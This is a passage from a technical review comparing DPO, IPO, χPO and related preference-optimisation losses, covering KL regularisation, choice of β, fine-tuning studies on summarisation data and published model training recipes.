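Both methods rely on the same wrong reward, but χPO's penalty on large probability ratios limits how far the probability of $a_2$ can rise. The problem is caused by poor coverage rather than near-certain preferences, since even a reward gap of 1 implies only 73% agreement.

DPO also lowers the probability of every response that could have appeared in the data, including $a_0$, which raters prefer to $a_3$. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the restricted set of reward functions, which lets the model infer rewards for responses nobody compared. The example is closer to a language model in this respect than an example with a free logit for each response would be.

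The example depends heavily on how the tie is broken. If a fair coin decided between the two reward functions, DPO's average true reward would be 0.50 and χPO's would be 0.49, because DPO gains as much from a correct guess as it loses from a wrong one. The example therefore shows that χPO is safer in the worst case, but not that it does better on average.

Huang and colleagues also say that no choice of $\beta$ lets DPO perform comparably to χPO. They support the full claim with a more elaborate construction in an appendix. In the simple example, a good choice of $\beta$ helps DPO considerably. With 1,000 comparisons and the wrong reward function, DPO at $\beta=0.145$ still puts 94% of the probability on $a_0$. χPO does better, putting 99.4% on $a_0$ at $\beta=0.05$, where DPO would put 96% on $a_2$.

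### Data from another source

Barla and colleagues compared DPO, χPO and their ensemble method, PEPO, on three responses with random rewards. The second response had a mean reward of 1.5, and the other two had a mean of 1. The responses were sampled with probabilities of 4%, 93% and 3%, so most of the data came from the second.

When the reference has the same probabilities as the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. DPO struggles because the data include few comparisons involving the two worse responses. In 100 comparisons, each of them is compared with the best response only about six or seven times, and raters choose the best one only about 60% of the time. In roughly half of such datasets, at least one of the worse responses will therefore win most of its comparisons with the best one.

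In the second version, the reference gives the third response a probability of 99.95% and the other two 0.025% each, while the data stay the same. PEPO still finds the best response once it has enough data, but χPO does not. Barla and colleagues attribute this to χPO treating a response as uncertain when it is rare under the reference, even though the data cover it well.

This explanation is right, but the choice of $\beta=0.001$ makes the failure unavoidable. Even if the mean rewards were known exactly, a gap of 0.5 at this $\beta$ would let χPO raise the best response's probability by a factor of only about 500, from 0.025% to 12%. More data can't change that, but with a $\beta$ ten times smaller, χPO would almost always choose the best response. But the trainer would have to know that the reference is misleading to choose the smaller $\beta$, which would also weaken χPO's protection against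 reward errors.

Another version removes the KL penalty and compares three rules: choosing the response with the highest estimated reward, choosing the response whose lowest reward estimate across an ensemble is highest, and maximising estimated reward minus 40 times the chi-squared divergence. With a reward gap of 0.5, the third rule's penalty is so strong that every response's probability stays within about 1% of its reference value. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned chi-squared penalty would perform.

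Barla and colleagues tested ensemble size separately, with 20 responses and five seeds. PEPO found the best response at every size they tried and learned fastest with three members, far fewer than its theorem requires. Larger ensembles learned more slowly because each member trains on a smaller share of the data.

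## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

To test directly whether KL regularisation weakens when preferences are near-certain, a researcher would train a language model on pairs with known preference probabilities, vary $\beta$, and compare how far the policy moves on near-certain pairs and on contested ones. None of the five studies in this section does that. They all compare the quality of trained models, which can fall for reasons unrelated to near-certain preferences. Two also measured how far the policy moved, which bears more directly on the argument. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov tracked margins and likelihoods during training in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (2025), and Huang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence.

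| Study | Model | Training data | $\beta$ tried | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | T5, 770M parameters | Pairs of Reddit summaries | DPO 0.1 to 1, IPO 0.05 to 0.5 | Quality, margins, likelihoods |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 1B | Pairs of Reddit summaries | 0.005 and 0.05 | Quality, KL |
| Calandriello and colleagues | T5, 770M | The policy's own summaries, compared by a preference model | 0.1 to 10 | Quality |
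| Rho | Qwen2.5, 7B | 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries | 0.01 to 0.1 | Quality, gradient size |
| Fisch and colleagues | PaLM 2-XS | 30,000 relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries | DPO 0.01 to 100, IPO 0.01 to 25 | Quality |

(Agarwal and colleagues write IPO's loss as $(\beta h-1)^2$, so the table shows half their $\beta$ values to match the form used earlier.) All five studies use comparisons released by OpenAI's summarisation project, so almost all the evidence comes from one task.

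### Margins and likelihoods over a long run

Agarwal and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each. At regular intervals, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the policy's summaries with those of the starting model. DPO did best at $\beta=0.1$. IPO did about equally well at all three values, and the published curves use the middle one. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first and peaked at around step 2,000. DPO then collapsed, while IPO stayed at its peak. If the training set was the 92,820 pairs that Calandriello and colleagues used, DPO peaked before finishing its first pass over the data, and the whole run made about seven passes.

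By the end of training, the average margin $h$ was 73 nats under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 73 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.93%. Raters of these summaries agree far less often than that, and the original project's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Even if they were nearly unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, an average margin of 73 would be right only if about one rater in eight million dissented on the near-unanimous pairs. DPO had evidently gone well past the raters' real preferences and was fitting individual labels as if they were certain.

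This is the closest any of these studies comes to observing the weakening in a language model, but the evidence is incomplete. A batch average does not show whether the margins were largest on the clearest pairs, and the paper gives final margins for only one value of $\beta$ per loss. According to Rho, 97,712 of the summary pairs have a labeller's confidence score, and these scores are spread fairly evenly from barely sure to very sure. A researcher could run a better test by sorting these pairs by confidence and comparing their margins at several values of $\beta$.

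IPO's average margin of 4.7 nats is puzzling because the target at the reported setting is 2, and at the minimum of a squared loss the average should not exceed the target. The smallest $\beta$ tested has a target of 10. At that setting, a policy that had learned the raters' split instead of memorising labels would have an average margin of $10\times(2\times0.73-1)=4.6$. The closeness to 4.7 may be a coincidence, but it seems possible that the figure was attributed to the wrong run.

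The likelihoods of both responses fell slightly under IPO and steeply under DPO. Under DPO the rejected response's likelihood fell faster, so the margin kept growing while the model became less and less likely to produce either summary. Some decline is normal after supervised fine-tuning, but both runs began from the same model, which suggests that the choice of loss caused the difference.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the fall in likelihood caused the fall in quality, and note that their results match earlier reports of collapse, including a 2024 study of over-optimisation led by Rafailov. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but no run kept the likelihoods from falling to test whether quality would then hold. The judge's instructions may also have affected the size of the drop. They specified "very short" summaries, so a policy that drifted towards longer ones would lose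 comparisons for that reason alone.

A further experiment suggests that DPO's built-in tie to the reference had little effect. The researchers also trained with the reference removed from the loss, so that $h$ became the policy's own log odds. For DPO, this made no visible difference to quality against the starting model, which still collapsed, with a final average of 72.9. When the judge compared the two DPO versions directly, it slightly favoured the one without the reference early on and strongly favoured the one with it after step 5,000, by which time both were poor. For IPO, keeping the reference gave consistently better summaries.

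The runs also included an explicit KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, which did not prevent the collapse. At that strength, a divergence of 100 nats adds only 0.5 to the loss, less than the DPO loss of 0.69 at the start of training. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a stronger explicit penalty would have worked.

### Curvature as an explanation

Agarwal and colleagues attribute IPO's stability to the shape of its loss. If a loss has a second derivative of at least $c$ around its minimum, a policy whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a mean squared margin error of at most $2\varepsilon/c$. If the loss is flat, a policy can have nearly the lowest possible loss and still have margins that are badly wrong.

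They use this to bound the KL divergence between the trained policy and a benchmark policy, which minimises the expected loss on every pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, the benchmark is the RLHF optimum. The bound tightens as $c$ grows and loosens as coverage gets worse.

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. DPO's loss, as a function of $\beta h$, has curvature $\sigma(\beta h)\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. At the population optimum, where $\sigma(\beta h)=p$, this equals

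$$p(1-p),$$

which is exactly the reciprocal of the logit's slope. So this explanation and that of Azar and colleagues describe the same thing from two sides: where the logit is steep, the DPO loss is flat. An excess loss of 0.001 permits an error in $\beta h$ of about 0.09 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.45 when $p=0.99$.

The paper gives curvatures in $\beta h$ of 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO at the average margins reached in training, a ratio of about 3,000. The theorem concerns curvature in $h$, which is found by multiplying each figure by the square of that method's $\beta$. This makes the gap wider.

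The bound assumes that some policy can reproduce the benchmark's margins on every pair, a condition that favours neither loss. For the squared loss, this requires preference probabilities to rise linearly with the reward gap, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. Their experiment also can't separate the effect of curvature from that of IPO's finite target.

### Longer training and weaker penalties

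Huang and colleagues varied both $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data. They trained with DPO and with χPO, their method, which penalises large probability ratios, and kept all other settings the same. GPT-4o then compared the final summaries with a baseline. The win rates below are percentages, with standard errors over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
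| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The dramatic results in the lower half of the table have little to do with near-certain preferences. At $\beta=0.005$, DPO's population optimum has a margin of about 330 nats even for an ordinary preference of 84%. A policy can degrade severely as it moves toward that optimum, even if no label makes a preference look more certain than it is.

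The upper half is more relevant. Repeating the data gives the model no new information about what raters want, only more chances to fit each label. DPO's decline from 55.8% to 38.0% is what we would expect from the one-label problem.

It can't be the only cause, though. Huang and colleagues evaluated a two-pass run every 250 steps and found that DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass and then fell. During the first pass, every pair is new to the model, so on average each update follows the population loss, which has finite targets unless raters really are unanimous. The early decline must therefore have another cause, such as probability moving to summaries that no rater saw. The DPO curve varied considerably between seeds at its peak, so the exact timing is uncertain, but a run by Agarwal and colleagues that peaked at step 2,000 supports the same conclusion.

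χPO kept improving through the first pass and then levelled off. It also stayed closer to the reference in KL divergence than DPO did at the same $\beta$. That is close to inevitable, because χPO applies the same coefficient to two divergences instead of one. A fairer comparison would raise DPO's $\beta$ until the two policies had moved equally far and then compare their quality. The largest $\beta$ in the table is 0.05, well below the values that worked best for DPO in other studies, so the experiment leaves open whether χPO moves in a better direction or simply moves less.

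At the standard setting of one pass with $\beta=0.05$, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO does better when $\beta$ is poorly chosen or training runs too long. Huang and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, but the table covers only one. χPO still lost eight points between the second and fourth passes at $\beta=0.05$. This fits the earlier result that its penalty alone does not make the margin finite on a single label, although χPO showed no such decline at $\beta=0.005$.

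### IPO against DPO when each has its own β

The same $\beta$ restrains the policy more under IPO than under DPO, so a comparison is fair only if each loss gets its own value. Calandriello and colleagues tried five values for each loss on an article summarisation task, using a preference model with 3 billion parameters. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, chose each loss's best combination of $\beta$ and checkpoint on validation prompts, and trained it again with three seeds. PaLM 2 rated the retrained online IPO models' summaries better than those of online DPO 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across pairings of seeds.

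A late collapse can't explain why DPO did worse, because the comparison used the best checkpoint. Having a single label per pair doesn't explain it either, because the preference model's estimate of $p$ gave DPO a finite target.

The chosen values of $\beta$ offer a clue. They were 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO, close to the factor of four that makes the two losses equally strict on evenly split pairs. In the two-response case, they imply these target margins:

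| Preference probability $p$ | IPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 1.84 |

After tuning, the two losses have almost the same targets on ordinary pairs and differ only on pairs where the modelled preference is nearly certain. DPO should go wrong on those pairs, according to the argument about the logit. The results are not broken down by preference strength, so this remains an interpretation.

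Calandriello and colleagues offer different evidence that IPO regularises more strongly than DPO. As they raised $\beta$, IPO's win rate against a reinforcement learning baseline fell much faster than DPO's, which they say matches the findings of Azar and colleagues. But the same factor of four would make IPO's win rate fall faster even if no preference were close to certain.

A third loss in their comparison helps separate the possible explanations. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\beta h)$, whose gradient is zero once $\beta h$ exceeds 1. Like IPO, it has a finite stopping point, but unlike IPO it is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature, and its target stays at 1 for every $p$ above one half. Online SLiC did no better than online DPO (PaLM 2 preferred it 50.7% of the time), and online IPO beat it 60.8% of the time, so a finite stopping point was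 evidently not enough by itself. The best $\beta$ for SLiC was 10, the largest value tried, so a wider search might have improved its results.

Rho reports much worse results for IPO. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one pass with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and tuned $\beta$ for each method on separate validation data. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts in both orders, and a method won only if Gemini chose its summary both times. Rho's margin-adaptive DPO beat IPO by 65 to 68 percentage points (wins minus losses), depending on the sampling temperature, but beat ordinary DPO by only 31 to 35. Rho did not compare IPO and DPO directly, but the gap strongly suggests that DPO was better.

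Rho attributes IPO's poor results to its uniform target being too rigid, which seems doubtful for the values he tried. At $\beta=0.01$, IPO's target is 50 nats, whereas DPO's target at $\beta=0.1$ is about 17 nats for an 84% preference, so IPO had room to move at least as far as DPO. It is just as likely that the regularisation was too weak, because the settings that worked for IPO in the two T5 studies included 0.25 and 1, both above the top of Rho's range. Rho also trained for only a single pass, which gives DPO little time to collapse, so IPO's main advantage in the long T5 run could not appear.

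When each loss is tuned separately, IPO keeps its advantage over DPO in both studies of 770-million-parameter T5 models, but not in the study of a 7-billion-parameter model. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to model size. In the T5 study by Agarwal and colleagues, the advantage depends heavily on when training stops. IPO and DPO improved at a similar rate at first, so using DPO's best checkpoint would make IPO's advantage much smaller than the final scores suggest.

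### Training data with a skewed length preference

Fisch and colleagues tested whether DPO, IPO and their own methods could cope with misleading data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human comparisons, then used it to relabel every pair and to score the finished policies, so the experiment had a known right answer. When one summary had at least 10% more tokens than the other, the oracle scored the longer one higher 61% of the time.

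They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% in steps of ten points. Every label in these sets agrees with the oracle, and only the selection of pairs is skewed. In a set where longer summaries win 20% of the time, a model can easily learn that short summaries are better, even though the oracle tends to prefer longer ones overall.

Relabelling of this kind normally always picks the summary the oracle scored higher as the winner. If that was done here, every preference in the experiment is certain by construction, as in the synthetic experiments of Gao and colleagues.

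Besides DPO and IPO, they trained four variants:

- distillation from one reward model trained on the same skewed data
- pessimistic DPO, which adds a forward KL penalty to DPO's loss
- distillation with that same penalty
- distillation from an ensemble of five reward models, also with the penalty

The ensemble members learned from subsets in which longer summaries won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, and the loss used whichever member the policy already matched best. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about five passes through the data. A validation set determined which checkpoint and $\beta$ to keep.

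All the methods improved on the starting model at every level of skew. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally came first. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best, again beating DPO and IPO. These differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

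IPO has a finite target margin but still did worse than distillation, so limiting the margin was not what made distillation better. Pessimistic DPO also has a finite margin and showed no benefit over the distillation methods, but its penalty was weak. The coefficient $\gamma$ rose from 0.0001 to only 0.01 during training, and values this small hardly restrain the policy in the earlier two-response example.

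Distillation may have performed better because its targets vary between pairs, or because they come from a separate reward model, which Fisch and colleagues say generalises better than the reward implied by a DPO policy. The experiment can't show which matters more.

The ensemble's success also depended on knowing what was wrong with the data. Fisch and colleagues trained its reward models on data that favoured different summary lengths. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often ended up closest to a reward model trained on data favouring long ones. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of a single reward model brought no gain. The result shows how to correct a bias that the trainer has already identified, which is much easier than correcting an unknown one.

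They also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues without adding any skew, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge the answers:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single-model distillation against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
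| Single-model distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Fisch and colleagues call the improvement over DPO modest. Single-model distillation tied exactly with DPO in the direct comparison. It would take about 5,000 comparisons to put the ensemble's 2.8-point lead two standard errors from zero. On ordinary data with well-chosen settings, DPO did about as well as methods that avoid its infinite margins.

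These results all concern final quality. The procedure keeps only the best checkpoint, so it discards the part of a run in which weakened regularisation would do the most damage. The helpfulness results are still useful to people training models because they suggest that validation can either hide the problem or prevent most of it.

### Choosing β, and treating pairs differently

Because training stops long before the optimum, the choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal for DPO, as the win rates from Huang and colleagues show. In the length experiment, Fisch and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ for both DPO-style methods and IPO was higher when the data favoured short summaries. Those data sets conflicted with the oracle's tendency, so the result is consistent with the penalty protecting the model from misleading data.

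No single value of $\beta$ works across these studies. The best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.1 in the offline T5 runs and 5 in the online ones, a 50-fold difference between models of the same size on similar tasks. This may be partly because online training uses summaries the policy is likely to generate, so a small change in their relative odds changes what the policy produces.

The best $\beta$ may also differ between pairs in one dataset, as Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 when they introduced β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each training batch. According to Rho's summary of their findings, a high $\beta$ works best for pairs with a large reward gap, where it prevents overfitting, and a low $\beta$ works best for close pairs, where it lets the model learn from a weak signal. The finding about large gaps agrees with the theory, since DPO overstates the gap most on pairs where raters seem unanimous.

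Rho's method adjusts each pair separately. It beat β-DPO by 2 to 11 points, with the largest lead at the highest sampling temperature, and his ablation shows which half of the idea matters more. The figures are wins minus losses against the original Qwen model, in percentage points:

| Version | Lead over the original model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 42 to 45 |
| Only the changes to clear pairs | 48 to 52 |
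| Only the changes to close pairs | 80 to 83 |

Restraining the policy on clear pairs, which directly addresses the weakened KL regularisation, added about seven points, while changing how the policy learned from close pairs added nearly forty. When Rho compared the full method with the close-pairs version, the two were level at most temperatures, but the full method led by 5.2 points when the model always chose the most likely next token.

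Rho concludes that the improvement comes from learning more strongly from close pairs. But his weighting also discounts close pairs whose labels disagree with the reward model, so the gain could come mostly from ignoring labels that are probably wrong. The ablation changes both at once, so it cannot separate these explanations. Under either one, overconfidence about clear pairs accounted for only a small part of DPO's underperformance in a single pass over this dataset.

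He also ran a stress test in which he reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs, choosing only pairs with a large estimated gap. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude unless he applied the rule that resets the weight to 1 when the reward model's scores strongly contradict the label, which kept them close to those of ordinary DPO. This confirms that the method is numerically stable, but ordinary DPO was stable by the same measure, and a policy can still drift a long way over many steps when the gradients are small.

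Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024 to update the reference policy during training, and Fisch and colleagues list this among the attempts to fix DPO's problems. Each update lets the policy move further from the original model, as in the repeated rounds of IPO described earlier. At the end of the long T5 run, where $\beta h$ had reached 7.3 on average, replacing the reference with the current policy would make DPO's gradient on a typical pair about 750 times larger, and the policy would start moving again. Updating the reference may still improve a model whose original reference was poor, but any improvement would come from letting the policy move further.

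## What published training recipes do

Of eleven training recipes that model developers published between 2024 and 2026, nine use DPO, usually with some added restraint, and none uses IPO. One of the nine follows DPO with an objective that accounts for how much better the preferred response is. Six of the eleven include reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and at least four of those six also use DPO.

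These counts are a poor guide to which loss is best. Developers often pick a method because it needs little compute or is already in their code, and they borrow from each other's recipes. Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid all come from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 reuses that institute's prompts and its version of DPO. The counts also leave out the strongest current models, because closed laboratories publish so little about preference tuning.

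### Two recipes from 2024

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 using DPO with $\beta=0.1$. Meta also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better. Annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, but Meta used these ratings only to filter the data, keeping pairs from the top two levels. Meta also removed a margin term from the reward model's loss because the term helped less as the dataset grew.

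Filtering makes each label more reliable, since raters seldom disagree when the difference between two responses is large. But it also leaves a dataset of mostly strong preferences, for which the KL penalty is weakest.

NVIDIA's team trained Nemotron-4 340B on preference pairs labelled mostly by a reward model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that DPO made both responses less likely as the likelihood gap between them widened, and that long training improved some benchmark scores while lowering others. The team argues that DPO is "ignorant of the quality gap" because it uses only the order of the two responses. It therefore keeps widening the likelihood gap even when the rejected response is nearly as good, and the model unlearns good answers. This is the one-label problem again, although the team already had a score for each response and DPO discarded it.

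Their alternative, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), uses the reward model's gap $\Delta r$ in place of the label. In the form they used, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{coin with heads probability }\sigma(\Delta r)\,\big\|\,\text{coin with heads probability }\sigma(\beta h)\big).$$

Up to a constant, this is the DPO loss for a pair on which a share $\sigma(\Delta r)$ of raters agree. Its minimum is at $\beta h=\Delta r$, the same target as reward distillation. The gradient of reward distillation's squared loss keeps growing as the margin overshoots, whereas RPO's gradient past the target never exceeds $\beta(1-\sigma(\Delta r))$, which is 0.7% of $\beta$ when the gap is 5. So RPO gives near-certain preferences a finite target but does little to stop the policy from passing it.

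The team ran DPO for one pass over 160,000 pairs, then three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs. Each RPO round used the previous policy as its reference, so margins could add up across rounds. The first RPO round improved the model on every task, but it also involved more training and a larger dataset, so the new loss may not explain all of the improvement.

### Adding a likelihood term

Both teams added a second term to their preference losses that rewards the model for making the preferred response more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes it as $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w)/|y_w|$, where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Meta used $\alpha=0.2$ to preserve formatting and stop the preferred response's probability from falling. For its DPO stage, NVIDIA tried weights between 0.00001 and 0.001, and selected pairs with high-quality preferred responses so that the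 model would not learn to imitate poor ones. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a later recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers, uses a weight of 1 and a single pass over the data.

Unlike the similar term in pessimistic DPO, this one can't make the margin finite, because it pushes the preferred response's probability in the same direction as DPO does. But it helps with responses outside the data. In the earlier example, where A beat B and nobody judged C, the optimum with this term puts all the probability on A.

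The term also matters more late in training than early. Responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens. If Meta averaged the term over tokens, as in the textbook's formula, the term's push on the preferred response's log probability was $0.2/284\approx0.0007$. DPO's push starts at 0.05 and falls below 0.0007 only when the margin passes about 50 nats.

### Length normalisation

The most common change in the later recipes is to divide each response's log ratio by its number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) explains that a sum over tokens can be larger for a longer response, so when two responses differ in length, the gap between their sums partly reflects length rather than quality.

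Tülu 3 helped establish the practice. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows Tülu 3's recommendation and uses $\beta=5$ for seven of the eight models it fine-tunes. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the normalised loss the OLMo setting and also trains OLMo 2 with $\beta=5$. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Limite 1B* use the same value, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses $\beta=25$ for its 70-billion-parameter model.

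These values are much larger than Llama 3's 0.1 but aren't directly comparable, because they apply to a loss normalised by response length. If both responses have $L$ tokens, the normalised loss at $\beta$ equals the ordinary DPO loss at $\beta/L$. The table converts the published values to ordinary DPO values, assuming 250-token responses, and gives the margin at DPO's population optimum for a pair on which 84% of raters agree.

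| Recipe | Published $\beta$ | Ordinary $\beta$ at 250 tokens | Target margin, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, DPO stage | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 550 to 5,500 |
| Olmo 3, Limite 1B | 5 | 0.02 | 83 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, offline stage | 25 | 0.1 | 17 |

At 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning trace, a normalised $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.0005. The target margin is then about 3,300 nats, or 0.33 nats per token. With one label per pair, the target is infinite in every row, because dividing by length doesn't give the loss a minimum.

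*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also notes that normalisation lowers the effective $\beta$. Adding normalisation to its own token-weighted loss significantly hurt results on two benchmarks. The paper criticises the normalised loss for maximising average reward per token rather than the reward of the whole response.

With $\beta$ this low, these models probably stay near the reference because training is short. Tülu 3, Olmo 3, the offline stage of Apertus 1.5, Nemotron-4's DPO stage and Selene Mini all make a single pass over the preference data.

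### Making preferences more certain on purpose

For many of their preference pairs, the Olmo 3 developers took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. For others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool that always included weak models, and the worst response became the rejected one. They did this because pairs of uniformly good responses taught the model little. These are average benchmark scores from their tests on a 7-billion-parameter development model:

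| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and newer response models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model against small model | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair combined | 60.4 |

This seems to risk the problem that Azar and colleagues described. If the larger model's response is always preferred and the policy can tell the two models' writing apart, the policy can predict the label on pairs it has never seen. The labels never conflict, so DPO's loss has no finite minimum even with unlimited fresh data. A single pass over the data therefore gives less protection than it does with human labels, which do conflict.

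The results are consistent with this. As the developers added more of these large-against-small pairs, scores on two benchmarks stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and further training either did not help or lowered them. A mathematics benchmark was still improving at that point. The developers cite Azar and colleagues to support stopping early, and they tune dataset size along with the learning rate. But drift towards unjudged responses could produce the same peaks, and the developers did not test IPO on these pairs.

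High-contrast pairs may work well despite the theory because their labels are more often right, so a large margin does less harm. Some of the labels are still wrong, though. The larger Qwen model averaged 83.2 on the benchmarks used to compare the two models, and the smaller one averaged 35.1. If those were independent success rates on the training prompts, the smaller model would be the successful one in about a tenth of the pairs where only one model succeeded.

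Results from the same recipe are a reason to leave out the likelihood term, which would have pushed the model to imitate the preferred responses. Further supervised training on those responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 72.9.

The Apertus 1.5 team also chose pairs for contrast. A judge model scores several responses to each prompt, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest, without using the scores themselves. The 70-billion-parameter model gets one offline pass, then online DPO at $\beta=0.1$ with eight new responses per prompt generated by the current policy. The 8-billion-parameter model skips the offline stage and generates twelve. Choosing the extremes can exaggerate the difference in quality. If all twelve responses were equally good and the judge's errors were independent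 and normally distributed, the top and bottom scores would still differ by about 3.3 standard deviations of those errors on average.

Sampling from the current policy seems to have mattered more than contrast between paired responses. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, online DPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 80.2 to 86.1. Offline DPO left it at 80.0, even though its pairs came from 24 models of very different quality. This supports the case for coverage, but it is weak evidence about near-certain preferences because both versions encourage them.

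### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

These recipes more often add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to DPO than replace DPO with it. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, where DPO comes before the final reinforcement learning stage, and of Apertus 1.5, where DPO comes after reinforcement learning. In the Olmo 3 team's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.7 with DPO alone, 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. These are single runs, so the small differences may be noise. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a preliminary investigation, applies only part of the Olmo 3 pipeline and ends with DPO.

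The argument about near-certain preferences doesn't apply to these rewards, so it gives no reason to drop the KL penalty. Olmo 3 nevertheless removes the penalty, which it describes as common practice. It says the removal lets the policy change more freely and reports that it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. The recipe keeps clipping, which limits how much each update gains from changing a token's probability but not the policy's total distance from the reference.

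Their results qualify the claim about over-optimisation. Training only on instruction-following tasks raised IFEval scores but lowered scores on AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates chat answers. Mixing in other tasks, including chat prompts scored by a language model, prevented the decline. When they extended the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score on a harder instruction-following test rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The mix of tasks seems to have partly replaced a KL penalty.

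*Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the KL penalty because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in memory on the team's two GPUs. DPO avoids this problem because its preference pairs are fixed, so a trainer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts. Reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training, so the reference model has to score them as they arrive. This scoring adds to the compute used for generation, which *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found was already the largest use of compute in reinforcement learning for the Olmo 3 models.

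Training without a KL penalty is also becoming a default. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which reports a research experiment rather than a model release, disables both common forms of the penalty and describes its settings as "fairly standard".

Some developers still use a KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines one with periodic resets of the reference policy to counter instability and loss of variety during long training. Because of the resets, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it ends up from where it started.

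Few recipes test the penalty by itself, but two research papers do. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with three algorithms, and removing the penalty changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point for each. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it made GRPO collapse on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, with errors increasing during training. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty kept each one close to the policy that had produced its latest samples. The collapse is therefore evidence for limiting the size of each update, which Olmo 3 and *Aryabhata 2* still do by clipping, and not for keeping a model close to a fixed reference.
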